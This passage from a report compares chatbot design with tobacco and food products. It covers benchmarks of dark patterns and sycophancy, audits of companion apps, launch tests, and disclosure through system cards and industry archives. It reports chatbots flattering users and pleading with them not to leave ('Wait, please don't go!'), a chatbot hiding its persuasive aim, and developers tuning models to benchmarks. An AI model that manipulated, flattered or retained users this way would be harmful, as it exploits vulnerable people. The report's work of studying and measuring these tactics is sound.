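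Chatbots are harder to inspect than cigarettes because they adapt to each user. A laboratory can analyse one cigarette and learn about the whole brand, but a tester who talks to a chatbot mainly learns how it treats the tester. Adaptation could also help users, if a chatbot learned which of them need encouragement to go to bed.

Developers can change a chatbot for everyone almost overnight. OpenAI took about a day to restore an earlier GPT-4o, while a cigarette company that changes its recipe has to make and ship new packs. Chatbot developers therefore have less excuse for leaving a known fault in place. But a harmful change can spread just as fast, and an inspector's findings may be out of date after the next update. Sudden changes can also hurt people who are attached to the old version, and AIBM notes withdrawal-like symptoms among users of companion services that shut down. Developers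 can't, however, update copies that people have downloaded and run on their own computers.

Chatbot companies also have records of use that tobacco companies never had. Philip Morris had to wire volunteers to EEG machines to study their reactions, and it could not see when its customers smoked in private. A chatbot company can see when people return, what they talk about and how they try to leave. Claims Journal's *If AI Is Addictive, Where Does The Responsibility Lie* (2026) argues that companies own the data needed to work out which features encourage or relieve addiction, and would also profit from the addiction. A company with this data can less plausibly claim not to know which features are addictive. But the records include things people confided to the chatbot, so sharing them with outside researchers could violate users' privacy in a way that sharing cigarette sales figures could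 not.

Finally, the AI developers discussed here have no ownership link to tobacco companies. The Kraft papers may suggest what to look for, such as research on customers' guilt, but an accusation about what OpenAI, Meta or xAI intended needs evidence from the company accused.

### When is a safer version really safer?

The history of cigarette filters and low-fat snacks is a reason to be suspicious when a company announces a safer chatbot, but the change isn't necessarily cosmetic. Changing how a product delivers its reward can remove most of the danger, as it does with the nicotine patch.

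A "less sycophantic" chatbot would be a real improvement if it answered people more frankly when they were wrong and they made better decisions as a result. It would resemble a low-fat snack if it scored better on a test but still gave people the same agreement in another form. One person Hiniker and colleagues interviewed found most chatbots too agreeable but liked Gemini, Google's chatbot, because it "knew how to flatter you without making it obvious." A test that counted compliments might well miss that kind of flattery. A chatbot could also improve its score by avoiding verdicts. It would then not endorse a bad plan, but it wouldn't warn the user about it either.

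People's behaviour can also undo a real improvement. Smokers compensated for filters, and a chatbot user who gets an unwelcome answer may similarly rephrase the question until the chatbot agrees, or move to a companion app. A developer would therefore have to look at what users do over several weeks as well as at the new model's answers. Some changes will only partly fix the problem, like the extra protein that reduced overeating in the feeding trial but didn't end it.

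"Teen-safe" could mean several things. A version without sexual content might still plead with a 14-year-old not to log off, which is a separate danger. Banning under-18s goes further, if the age checks work and teenagers don't switch to another service. The University of Melbourne's *We built AI friends but forgot the safeguards* welcomes such a ban by a leading companion company but warns that, without clear standards, the same problem will reappear under another name.

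Either kind of change can fail even when the company sincerely believes in it. The company is being deceptive if it knows the change doesn't work and keeps advertising it as safer.

### Is the alarm a moral panic?

*People are not becoming “AIholic”* (Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux, 2025) disputes the comparison's premise that people are becoming addicted to chatbots. It places talk of "ChatGPT addiction" in a long history of moral panics about new technology, especially technology that people adopt suddenly. Researchers had already developed at least four scales to measure the supposed addiction, all modelled on the criteria for drug problems. The paper argues that the label requires convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, distress and difficulty functioning in daily life, and that existing studies don't provide it. It warns of unnecessary treatment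 and excessive regulation of useful tools.

Calling social media use an addiction may itself do harm. Byrne (2026), in *“Social Media Is as Dangerous as Smoking” Is a Lie*, cites a 2025 study by Anderson and Wood in which 18% of Instagram users called themselves addicted but only 2% met a standard questionnaire's criteria for being at risk. In an experiment, describing ordinary Instagram use as an addiction made people feel less in control of it and blame themselves more. This is good evidence for choosing words carefully, but the 2% still matter, because in an app with 100 million users they would be 2 million people.

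Dongwook Yoon, who worked with Shen on the study of Reddit posts, calls AI addiction a growing problem that some researchers deny is real, in UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026). The posts describe people who felt anxious when they tried to quit and whose work or studies suffered, but they can't show how common such problems are.

In slides for the Milbank Quarterly webinar, Gearhardt gives a different reply, that the tobacco industry demanded more evidence to delay action. That is a fair warning about companies, but asking for evidence can still be reasonable even though tobacco companies once did it in bad faith. The history of moral panics doesn't show that chatbots are safe either, because people have worried needlessly about many new products but were right to worry about cigarettes.

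The amount of evidence needed depends on the decision. Diagnosing someone with an addiction should require strong evidence of the kind Ciudad-Fernández's team describes. Stopping a companion app from using guilt to keep people talking requires much less, because the tactic is manipulative whether or not it causes addiction. Techdirt's *The ‘Social Media Addiction’ Narrative May Be More Harmful Than Social Media* shows that the two questions can be separated. It accepts that companies design for engagement and that some people use social media in ways that harm their lives, but considers "addiction" the wrong way to describe the problem.

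After Babel's *Don't Give Your Child Any AI Companions* argues that we should presume technologies that radically alter childhood are harmful until someone shows they are safe. This presumption is easier to defend for a chatbot that simulates a best friend than for one that explains fractions.

### Are social media and gambling better comparisons?

Social media resembles chatbots more closely than food does in several respects. Both are software that companies can personalise, test on live users and judge by engagement. They can also share an owner, as with Meta, which runs Instagram and makes AI characters. Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch argue on After Babel that many of the companies responsible for the harms of social media are now building social chatbots, and that their record is a reason not to trust them with children.

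People stay on a social network partly because their friends are there. A chatbot's value doesn't depend on how many others use it, so a dissatisfied user can leave more easily, and competition may reward the chatbot that helps most. Saved memories and emotional attachment make leaving harder, as the campaign to keep GPT-4o suggests. A chatbot can also write whatever will appeal to one person, while a social feed has mostly had to choose from what other people posted.

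Shen and colleagues consider research on social media useful but insufficient, partly because chatbots have spread much faster. By their figures, ChatGPT reached 100 million active users in two months, while TikTok took nine months and Instagram took two and a half years. Fast adoption is a reason to study chatbots urgently, but it doesn't show that they affect people differently than social media does.

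Psychiatrists recognise gambling disorder as an addiction although gamblers don't ingest anything, so the absence of a drug doesn't prove that chatbots can't be addictive. Gambling and chatbots also both give unpredictable rewards. A chatbot may answer the same message differently each time, and someone who keeps pressing "regenerate" in the hope of a better reply behaves a little like a person at a slot machine.

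Making a machine seem human can also affect gambling. The British Psychological Society describes an experiment led by Paulo Riva in which students played online slot machines. Some were told that an algorithm determined the payouts, while others were told that the machine could decide whether they won and might choose to make fun of them. Those who thought of the machine as having intentions gambled away more. This suggests that a human-like manner can encourage people to continue, though the slot machine was presented as an opponent, which is very different from a chatbot presented as a friend.

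The comparison with gambling fails on what people get for their time. A casino sets the odds so that players lose money on average, while a chatbot often gives people what they came for, and most developers want its answers to be more reliable.

The tobacco comparison can be useful even if the products differ. Gearhardt and colleagues say that tobacco holds lessons for food because both industries optimised products for repeated use while emphasising personal responsibility and scientific uncertainty. That argument would equally justify comparing chatbots with social media or gambling. Tobacco and food are particularly useful because both have a long record of reformulation, and researchers have been able to check whether products sold as safer really were.

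## How can optimisation for craving be detected?

Cigarette testing shows how a product test can mislead when it leaves out the people who use the product. From 1966 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, generally allowed manufacturers to advertise tar and nicotine figures from a standard smoking machine. "Light" cigarettes scored well below ordinary ones on this test, but people did not smoke them the way the machine did.

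### How smokers beat the machine

The machine used to measure tar and nicotine took a two-second, 35 ml puff once a minute until the cigarette had burned down to a set length. Kozlowski, O'Connor and Sweeney (2001) explain in *Cigarette Design* that industry researchers picked these settings arbitrarily in the 1930s. By this measure, average tar in American cigarettes fell by 44% and average nicotine by 34% between 1968 and 1997.

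Manufacturers achieved this largely by piercing the filter with rings of tiny holes that mix air into the smoke. A smoker can cancel the effect by taking a bigger puff. If a fraction d of each puff is air, the puff has to grow by d/(1 − d) to deliver the same amount of smoke. Air made up 23% of a puff from a Marlboro Light, so a smoker needed a puff about 30% bigger, or 45 ml instead of 35, which takes little effort. Across 32 studies, smokers' puffs averaged 43 ml, taken every 34 seconds.

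Some smokers also covered the holes with their lips or fingers, usually without knowing that the holes existed. This made no measurable difference with Marlboro Lights, but it mattered for the brands with the lowest ratings. Carlton's smoke was 83% air, and a smoker would have needed impractically large puffs of 206 ml to make up for that by puffing alone. Covering the holes with the lips raised smokers' exposure to carbon monoxide by 239%.

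Tobacco companies understood this, and called a cigarette "elastic" if it had a low reading on the test machine but could give a smoker much more. In a 1984 document, British American Tobacco proposed developing such designs "irrespective of the ethics involved". Ten years later, R.J. Reynolds compared filters that had holes with filters that had slots. With one blend of tobacco, both delivered 0.11 mg of nicotine in the official test. When the machine took 50 ml puffs every 30 seconds instead, the filters with holes delivered 0.53 mg and those with slots delivered 0.67 mg.

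The FTC (2008) withdrew its guidance on cigarette tar and nicotine yields on 26 November 2008, explaining that the figures were likely to mislead people who expected a lower-rated cigarette to give them proportionately less tar. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Trade Commission Guidance Regarding Tar and Nicotine Yields in Cigarettes* (2008), the agency had not intended the smoking machine to replicate human smoking.

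Many chatbot benchmarks resemble the smoking machine. Researchers send a fixed list of messages, often one at a time, and score the answers. Real users rephrase, argue and come back the next day, so two chatbots with the same score may behave quite differently with them, just as cigarettes with the same machine reading could give smokers different doses. *CogManip* (2026), which tests for manipulation over several turns, criticises earlier benchmarks on these grounds. Benchmarks can also err in the opposite direction from the machine, which understated what smokers inhaled. Researchers who write messages to provoke bad behaviour may overstate how often ordinary users meet it.

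### Benchmarks of dark patterns

A benchmark needs only access to the model, so it is cheap to run and easy to repeat. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses 660 messages, written with help from language models, to provoke six kinds of dark pattern. These include favouring the developer's own products and "sneaking", which means changing the sense of a text when asked to summarise or rephrase it. The team sent each message once to each of 14 models and had three language models judge the answers. On average, 48% of answers contained the dark pattern being tested. The rate was 13% for sycophancy and 77% for user retention.

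For the 77% figure, the judges looked for attempts to create a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what a chatbot is. Despite its name, the figure does not measure whether users stay, because the test had no users. Kran and colleagues also conclude that some models are "explicitly designed" to favour their developers' products, but nobody can establish that from the models' answers alone.

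Liu, Jing and colleagues, in *DarkBench+*, extended the test to 2,088 messages in Chinese and English and ten categories, two of which apply only to models that display their reasoning. They tried it on nearly 40 models, the newest of them from 2025. The average rate was about 29% in English, but user retention was again high, at 75%. These are some of the English results:

| Model | All categories | User retention | Sycophancy |
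|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (thinking) | 11.7% | 40.9% | 0% |
| o3 | 18.9% | 59.1% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 20.3% | 36.4% | 1.8% |
| Grok-3 | 25.9% | 67.3% | 2.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.6% | 72.7% | 6.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 34.2% | 87.3% | 23.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43.6% | 84.4% | 33.0% |

Users were so attached to GPT-4o that they campaigned to keep it, yet it scored 36% for user retention in the English test, tied for the lowest of any model. It had scored 84% on the original *DarkBench*. The scores are not strictly comparable, because the two teams used different messages and judges, and OpenAI released several versions of GPT-4o. Both teams also tested the model without the standing instructions that OpenAI gives it in ChatGPT. Still, a measure that can vary this much for a model of the same name is a poor basis for a pass mark.

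For *INTIMA*, a study of companionship, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) wrote 368 messages based on psychological theory and users' posts. They sorted the chatbots' answers into those that encouraged a bond, maintained a boundary or did neither. Answers that encouraged a bond were much more common in all four models tested (Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude-4). Whether that is bad depends on the user, since the same warm answer may comfort one person and deepen another's reliance.

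Developers can also train models to score well on any public benchmark. Kran and colleagues recommend fine-tuning models on *DarkBench*. This might well improve the models, but the score would no longer be an independent check, because training might have corrected the behaviour only on the benchmark's messages. Developers would be similarly tempted to train models just to meet a legal limit, much as a food company can get a product under a hyper-palatability threshold by slightly reducing its sodium.

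### Does the answer change with the user?

Tests of sycophancy are more reliable when they compare a model with itself. Isley and colleagues took Reddit posts about personal conflicts and presented each one twice, once in the user's voice and once as a neutral account of other people. A model that judges independently should assign the same blame both times. The researchers scored each pair 1 if the model was softer on the user, 0 if it was harsher and 0.5 if the blame was the same, then averaged the scores.

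Three commercial models from 2026, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored between 0.47 and 0.50, where 0.5 is even. The older Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56. The newer models' scores are good news about one important kind of flattery, and they contrast with the study by Li and colleagues, in which seven models dropped at least 28% of their criticism when the story was the user's own. The newer models may be better, but the scoring also differs. In Isley's method, a softer verdict for one user cancels a harsher verdict for another, so a model could score 0.5 while being unfair to both.

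A change in instructions was also enough to alter the result. When the researchers told Claude and Gemini to engage more sympathetically with the user's point of view, their scores rose to 0.56 and 0.54. Companies routinely add instructions about tone to their products, so a test of the model without them may not describe the chatbot that people use. The scores hardly changed, however, when the models first reached a verdict and then rewrote it more sympathetically.

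Measures that look for praise or validation are less reliable because they also pick up tact. In Isley's data, a response's score for this kind of sycophancy correlated at 0.64 with how receptive it was to the other person's view. High ratings are not proof of flattery either. When the team asked 200 people to compare blunt human comments with more receptive versions that still told the asker they were wrong, people rated the receptive versions 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale. The preference was no weaker among those who thought the asker was at fault.

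Users have worked out similar checks. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, analysed 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. Some people asked a different chatbot the same question. Others reframed the question to see whether the answer changed, or pretended to be somebody else. One entrepreneur tested ChatGPT with deliberately bad business ideas and reported that it supported them all. These checks are good at exposing flattery, but people can't use them to find out whether they have developed a habit. About 1.4% of the discussion raised addiction, based on a keyword count of posts already selected for mentioning flattery or something like it.

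### Longer conversations

To get closer to real use, researchers can simulate a user who reacts. For *CompanionBench*, Liu, Chai and colleagues (2026) trained a model on tens of thousands of real conversations to play such a user, then had it talk to 28 chatbots for 20 turns each. The simulated user reveals some things only if the chatbot shows that it has understood, and withdraws if the chatbot judges, lectures or rushes. In one illustration, a woman says she is terrified of getting married. The chatbot that sounds the warmest calls her "sweetheart" and assures her that everyone feels this way, but she closes up in response.

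The most common failure was warmth with little real support. Chatbots built for role-play ranked near the bottom, and many chatbots were weak at challenging users when that would have helped. The test therefore distinguishes friendliness from support better than a single warmth score could. It is limited as a test for craving because it counts deeper disclosure as a success, and an app designed to make people depend on it would also encourage them to confide in it. The test also uses simulated users, who can't form a habit of returning every night.

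*AI Watchdog* describes a controlled experiment with real people. Participants complete two everyday tasks with a chatbot, including planning a trip, and the researchers insert ten manipulations at set points in otherwise natural conversations. After each manipulation, the participant has to make a choice, such as between two named brands, and can flag any message that seems manipulative. This shows whether a tactic changes what people do and whether they notice it. Because the researchers insert the tactics themselves, the experiment can't establish how often commercial chatbots use them.

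### Audits of companion apps

Much of what keeps people in an app is outside the conversation, in buttons, rewards and notifications that testing the model alone cannot reveal, so an auditor has to use the app itself. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort et al., 2026) examined Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi in November 2025. In each app, one researcher followed a script to sign up, explore the free features, then buy and cancel a subscription. The researcher also stayed away for 4 and 25 hours and recorded how the app tried to attract attention. Two people independently annotated the later recordings.

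They counted 87 cases of misleading, missing or delayed information, and 100 in which the design tilted or restricted a choice, such as a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny "X". They put another 89 cases in a category for patterns that earlier lists did not cover. Most of the tactics served to sell something, but several encouraged people to come back:

- Replika, Linky and Paradot gave users in-app currency for opening the app each day.
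- The same three apps had levels that tracked the "relationship" with a character, and reaching a new level unlocked features such as more intimacy.
- Linky had games in which users spent in-app currency on randomly drawn cards.
- When the researcher announced that they were going to cancel and delete the app, Nomi replied, "Wait, please don't go!"

The last item was a single message per app, so it is weaker evidence than De Freitas and colleagues' 200 scripted goodbyes per app. But a company could fix how its app responds to goodbyes and still send a plaintive notification four hours later, which only the broader audit would detect.

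The totals do not measure harm. Replika had 50 of the first two kinds of dark pattern and Paradot had 31, but an unclear price and a gambling game each count once, and an app with more screens gives an auditor more places to find problems. The two annotators also disagreed on 12% of the cases in the new category, twice the usual rate, often over whether an ordinary sales tactic had become manipulative. A walk-through covers only what a new user encounters, so it misses what happens to someone in the sixth month of use.

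Auditors at least have a good list of things to look for. Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026), in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology, reviewed hundreds of published lists of dark patterns and kept 37 that could apply to chatbots. They grouped them into five areas:

- using people's data and memories against their interests
- misleading them about what the chatbot is or can do
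- prolonging use beyond what they intended
- simulating a social or emotional bond
- pressing them to spend money

The typology covers effects on users, whether or not anyone intended them. Joshi and colleagues point out that a language model can produce a manipulative reply that no designer wrote, but that differences between platforms suggest design choices still matter. They give examples of each pattern but don't measure how often it occurs, so the typology can't be used to rank companies.

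The report covered in 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots* helps an auditor see past a feature's stated purpose. The article describes two of the report's examples. An app called Cute AI gave people who were leaving a choice between "no problem" and "still leave cruelly". OpenAI's reminder to take a break, which looks like a protection, offered the options "keep chatting" and "this was helpful", but no button for taking a break.

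### What only the company can check

None of these tests can establish what a developer optimised for. To find out, an auditor needs the company's records.

The most direct check is to give the company's own reward model pairs of answers that differ in one respect. An auditor could write a thousand frank answers, add a plea to keep talking to a copy of each, and count how often the copy scores higher. Shapira and colleagues used public reward models to run a similar test for agreement, but outsiders can't test private ones. If the copies usually scored higher, that would be strong evidence that training pushes the chatbot towards such pleas. If they didn't, that would be weaker reassurance, since the chatbot could still have learned to plead from the example answers it was trained on.

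Launch decisions need a separate check, because a company can train only for accuracy and then release whichever version people use most. An auditor would want to know which measures can block a launch and what the company did when measures conflicted, as they did over the GPT-4o update that OpenAI later withdrew. If the company had chosen the more heavily used version in every such conflict over two years, it would in effect be selecting for use, whatever its policy.

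Most useful of all would be a survey a week later that asks people whether the time was well spent.

### An invented launch test

Suppose a company randomly gives some users version A of its chatbot and others version B, with these results:

| Measure | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Average use per week | 100 minutes | 112 minutes |
| Satisfaction a week later, out of 10 | 7.1 | 6.8 |
| Wish they had used it less | 12% | 19% |

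A company that looked only at minutes would release version B. But the other two rows show that people value the time less afterwards and regret it more often. When use rises while satisfaction falls, something other than satisfaction is probably the reason people stay longer.

The 12 extra minutes would not be suspicious by themselves. If satisfaction had risen to 7.4 and regret had stayed at 12%, version B would most likely have been more useful, perhaps because it helped people practise their Spanish better. In Kleinberg's model of the impulsive user, too, the more useful product and the one harder to leave produced the same amount of use.

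The full pattern doesn't prove craving either. Version B might have become long-winded, so people take longer to get the same recipe and resent it. The company could check by comparing how long the same task takes in each version and seeing whether the extra minutes come before or after people have what they asked for. Extra minutes after someone has said goodbye would suggest a problem like the one De Freitas's team found.

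A difference in regret could also be chance, so the company has to survey enough people. Researchers usually want an 80% probability of detecting a real difference (the test's power) and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. For two percentages, p₁ and p₂, the number needed in each group is roughly:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With regret rates of 12% and 19%, this gives 7.84 × 0.2595 / 0.0049, or about 415 people per version. A slightly more exact formula gives about 420 per version, of whom roughly 50 would express regret with version A and 80 with version B.

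Getting 420 answers per version is easy for a company with millions of users, so cost is no excuse for leaving the question out. The drop in satisfaction is harder to confirm. If individual scores typically vary by about 2 points around the average, detecting a drop of 0.3 takes around 700 answers per version. The company would also have to invite many more people than it needs answers from. If one user in ten replies, 420 answers require 4,200 invitations. The people who reply may not be typical either. Someone who has deleted the app in disgust will probably ignore the survey, and someone who is too absorbed in the chatbot may ignore it too.

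### Harm confined to a few users

Averages can also hide who is affected. An average rise of 12 minutes a week could mean that every user chats for 12 minutes longer, or that one user in fifty chats for ten hours longer and the rest do not change.

Regret has the same problem. Suppose version B raises it from 12% to 50% among 2% of users and doesn't change it for the rest. Across all users, regret rises from 12% to just under 12.8%, and the company would need about 29,500 answers per version to detect the change. If it could identify the affected 2% beforehand, it would need answers from fewer than 30 of them per version.

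Before seeing the results, the company should choose which groups to examine, such as the heaviest users, people who mostly chat after midnight, or those who said at the start that they were lonely. If it searches through 20 groups afterwards, it should expect about one false alarm by chance. A company that can identify its most susceptible users to protect them can also use that information to keep them using the chatbot, and it may have to search their private conversations for either purpose.

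Benchmarks can miss manipulation that affects only a small group of users. A tester who wrote like an ordinary, level-headed person would have found nothing wrong with the manipulative chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained. Testers are more likely to detect this behaviour if they write the same request as different kinds of users, including someone who seems isolated or easily led, and compare the answers. This works only if they think of the right kind of user. Complaints and case reports are biased, but they may suggest which kinds to try.

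### Trials over months

A launch test measures wanting only indirectly, through use. A longer trial can measure wanting separately from liking. Kirk and colleagues did this, but their participants had to use the chatbot on a schedule.

A stronger trial would leave people free to open the chatbot or ignore it. Researchers could message participants at random moments to ask how much they want to use it, and ask after each session how much they enjoyed it. Near the end, they could ask participants to go three days without it. If a version creates craving, wanting should climb while enjoyment stays level or falls, and more people should give in during the three days than with another version. If a chatbot is merely useful, wanting and enjoyment should rise and fall roughly together, and people should miss it mainly when they have a task for it. Participants' behaviour matters as much as their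 answers because the two can conflict, as when the cocaine users in Robinson and Berridge's example kept pressing a button they called worthless.

The trial would also need a comparison group doing a different activity, because any pleasant daily routine can become a habit. In one small study, word games were more habit-forming than an AI companion.

Such trials are slow and expensive, and a developer may have replaced the chatbot before the results are ready. They are also poorly suited to finding rare harm. If one person in fifty is susceptible, a trial that divides 2,000 people between two versions will have about 20 susceptible people in each group, and fewer if the researchers exclude anyone with a history of addiction or mental illness, as they often do for safety. Researchers could recruit a larger number of susceptible people, but they would then have to watch each participant closely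 and be ready to withdraw the chatbot from anyone who was losing control of their use.

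## What should companies have to disclose, and does disclosure help?

A company could run every test in the previous section and keep the results to itself. Governments can make it publish them, but the benefit depends on who receives the information and what they can do with it. Warnings are for users, and product labels help buyers compare brands. Regulators, courts and researchers can use internal records to check what a company says about itself.

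### Warnings on cigarettes

In a 2016 trial published in JAMA Internal Medicine, Noel Brewer and colleagues tested cigarette warnings on 2,149 American smokers. For four weeks, half of them had graphic pictures on their packets, while the others had only the usual text on the side. About 40% of the smokers with pictures tried to quit, compared with 34% of the others. By the end, 5.7% of those with pictures and 3.8% of those with only text had gone at least a week without smoking.

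That is roughly one extra person in 50, which is worthwhile because tens of millions of people smoke and printing a picture costs almost nothing. But the great majority of smokers saw the pictures every day and kept smoking.

### Telling people that a chatbot is a machine

The usual warning for chatbots is a notice that the user is talking to an AI, which the European Union and some American states now require. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested such a notice on 1,500 British adults. Each person had a short conversation about a policy with a chatbot instructed to argue for one side and hide that it was doing so. One group saw no notice, another saw a prominent AI label before and during the conversation, and a third saw the same label and also read the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its aim.

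People who saw no notice moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale, and people who saw only the AI label moved 13.1 points. People who read the instructions moved 6.3 points. Of the people who saw only the label, 98% remembered it. But almost everyone in the group without a label also knew they were talking to an AI, so people learned little from the label.

The label did not noticeably lower the chatbot's warmth rating either, but the instructions lowered it by 5 points. This hints that disclosing a chatbot's purpose might weaken people's bond with it, but we can't tell from a few messages about policy how disclosure would affect an attachment that has grown over months. People who read the instructions also wrote slightly more messages than the group without a notice, perhaps because they were arguing back, so making people more sceptical may not reduce the time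 they spend with a chatbot.

Rauh and colleagues doubt that a single notice is enough for companion apps whose design and business model encourage frequent, intimate conversation. Repeating the notice may not help either, because people can become attached without forgetting that they are talking to an AI. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes users who feel connected to a chatbot even though they know it can't care for them. One Replika user wrote that the companion "does genuinely make me happy" despite being an AI.

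Repeated reminders that a chatbot isn't human could even do harm, according to an opinion paper by Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, summarised in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. People often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them, and confiding tends to deepen attachment. A reminder might also make an isolated person feel lonelier. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo are most concerned that someone in despair might want to leave this world to join the chatbot. One young person who died by suicide expressed that wish in a final message. They offer these concerns as reasons for research and have not run an experiment.

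A little evidence supports the other side. PsyPost reports a study in which people revealed more to a chatbot introduced as human, though the effect was modest. Plainly stating that a chatbot is a machine might therefore lead some people to reveal less.

The disagreement matters most for the timing of reminders. Tech Policy Press suggests that lawmakers consider limiting periodic reminders to emotional or intimate conversations, where Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think they could do the most harm. A clear notice at the start is easy to justify because nobody should have to guess whether they are talking to a machine. Repeating it at emotional moments is risky until someone tests the effect.

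### Reminders to take a break

No published trial seems to have shown whether break reminders reduce dependence on chatbots. The closest evidence is from short-video apps, which already show people how long they have been watching. *Can't Stop* (2026) compared such reminders with interventions that build up gradually while a person scrolls. People started another session within five minutes of the last in 13.7% of cases. Some may have stopped only to answer a message, and others may have been trying to earn more from the study. Still, a company that counts every closed app as a successful break will overstate how well its reminders work.

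Most chatbot reminders appear after a long session, which may be the wrong trigger. *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, which surveyed young adults, suggests that frequent use and changes in use over time are better signs of dependence than session length. Someone who opens a chatbot forty times a day for two minutes each time would never see the reminder. Companies also write their own reminders and may not make them easy to act on. For example, one OpenAI version had no button for taking a break.

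### Labels that change the product

Food labels have a better record than warnings about machines, partly because they can influence manufacturers as well as shoppers. Since June 2016, Chilean law has required black octagons on the front of packaged food and drink high in sugar, sodium, saturated fat or calories. Lindsey Smith Taillie and colleagues estimated in PLOS Medicine in 2020 that households then bought 23.7% less of the labelled drinks than earlier trends predicted. They bought more of other drinks, so the calories in all the drinks they bought fell by only 7.5%. The law also restricted advertising to children and banned sales of labelled products in schools, so we can't attribute the whole change to the labels.

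Some manufacturers also changed their recipes. Marcela Reyes and colleagues found that the share of products above at least one of the limits fell from 51% to 44% after the law's first stage began. A label can therefore help people who never read it, but it can also encourage a company to do just enough to get under the limit.

A chatbot label would need a measurement as dependable as grams of sugar, and none exists yet. Two benchmarks of dark patterns gave GPT-4o very different scores for user retention, and a chatbot's behaviour also changes with its updates, its instructions and the person using it. An official score based on a poor test could reassure the people who most need to be careful, as the tar figures for light cigarettes did.

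### What system cards report

A system card, the report a developer publishes about a model's abilities and safety tests, is the closest thing a chatbot has to a product label. System cards have begun to cover emotional reliance. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compared two versions of ChatGPT's default model on conversations that might encourage unhealthy attachment. The August 2025 version complied with company policy in 50.7% of cases and the October version in 97.6%.

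The improvement is probably real, but smaller than the figures suggest. OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the older version was bound to score poorly, and a newer version would usually score better even if little had changed. OpenAI acknowledges that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. A language model graded the responses against OpenAI's own policy.

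By September 2026, OpenAI was testing longer conversations with simulated users who try to provoke bad answers. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the new model did better on emotional reliance than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, both in these conversations and in separate tests for users under 18. The score for the simulated conversations is the share of the chatbot's messages that comply with policy, which can understate how many conversations include a failure. If 99% of messages comply and failures occur independently, about 39% of conversations with 50 chatbot messages will contain at least one failure.

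In the card, OpenAI also warns readers not to compare the scores with those in earlier cards, because its policies, graders and tests change. The warning is honest, but these changes mean that nobody can use the cards to track emotional reliance from year to year, let alone compare companies.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has no separate heading for sycophancy or emotional reliance, but its reviewers say that in conversations about disordered eating, the new model was less likely than the previous one to promise unconditional availability or present itself as a confidant. Results in another test depended heavily on whether the model had standing instructions. Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately throughout 60% of long conversations about suicide and self-harm without them, and throughout 94% with the ones Anthropic uses in its own app. Both figures are useful,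 since a parent choosing an app needs the 94% figure and a business building its own product on the model needs the 60% figure.

Anthropic's research on how people use Claude is a more useful disclosure because it gives a rate of sycophancy in real use and identifies where the problem is worst. Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people sought guidance and 25% of those about relationships. It then wrote training examples based on the situations that led to sycophancy, and the next version, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic half as often in relationship guidance. Outsiders still have to trust Anthropic's judgement of what counts as sycophantic.

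All these figures describe the chatbot's answers. They don't show how many users wish they could stop using it, or whether the company chose the model because people came back to it more often. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) notes that, apart from a few reports by OpenAI and Anthropic, the public knows little about how chatbots behave with hundreds of millions of people.

### How the tobacco files became public

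The tobacco companies did not volunteer the records that exposed them. In 1994 an anonymous whistleblower leaked a few thousand pages from Brown & Williamson, an American cigarette maker, and one set reached Stanton Glantz, a professor at UCSF, who gave it to the university's library. The company sued to have the papers removed and lost, according to UCSF Library.

Far more documents became public when states sued the industry over the cost of treating smokers, because the settlements required companies to open the files they had produced for the cases. The library's archive began with 40 million pages. Under a later racketeering judgment, the companies continued to release new documents, and a related order required them to pay $6.25 million towards public access and specified how they must index their papers (UCSF, 2011). Their duty to post documents ended in September 2021, when they were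 to stop maintaining their own sites. *Tobacco documents* (2021) explains that the university will keep its copies available indefinitely. Colliver puts the whole collection at 19 million records, including papers from the opioid, chemical, food and fossil fuel industries.

The index and the permanent archive matter as much as the number of pages, because unsorted documents are almost as hard to learn from as secret ones. Researchers have used the Minnesota files alone in more than 500 peer-reviewed studies, according to an article carried by SEATCA, a tobacco-control alliance in South-East Asia. Lawyers found evidence in the files that companies knew filtered and "light" cigarettes were no safer, which smokers could not have learned from a warning on a packet.

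The food industry has no comparable archive of its own. Schmidt notes that manufacturers usually keep the design of ultra-processed food a trade secret. The Lunchables papers became public only through the lawsuits over smoking, and Schmidt's study did not appear until 38 years after the product went on sale. Litigation could take just as long to open chatbot companies' files, and by then the models in question would no longer be in use.

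### What a useful disclosure would contain

More disclosure does not always help. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines rules that make developers describe their training data and finds three common failures. A rule may not require the information needed for its purpose, the answers may go unchecked, or accurate answers may change nothing. The paper is about privacy and copyright, but the same failures would make a disclosure about craving useless. A list of datasets, for example, would not show whether a developer rewarded its model for getting a thumbs up.

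A better rule would start from what outsiders need to know:

| Subject | A disclosure that reveals little | A disclosure that would help |
|---|---|---|
| User signals in training | The company uses feedback to improve its models | Clicks, continued conversations and return visits listed separately, with the weight of each |
| Launch decisions | The company tests models before release | The measures that can block a launch, and which prevailed when they conflicted |
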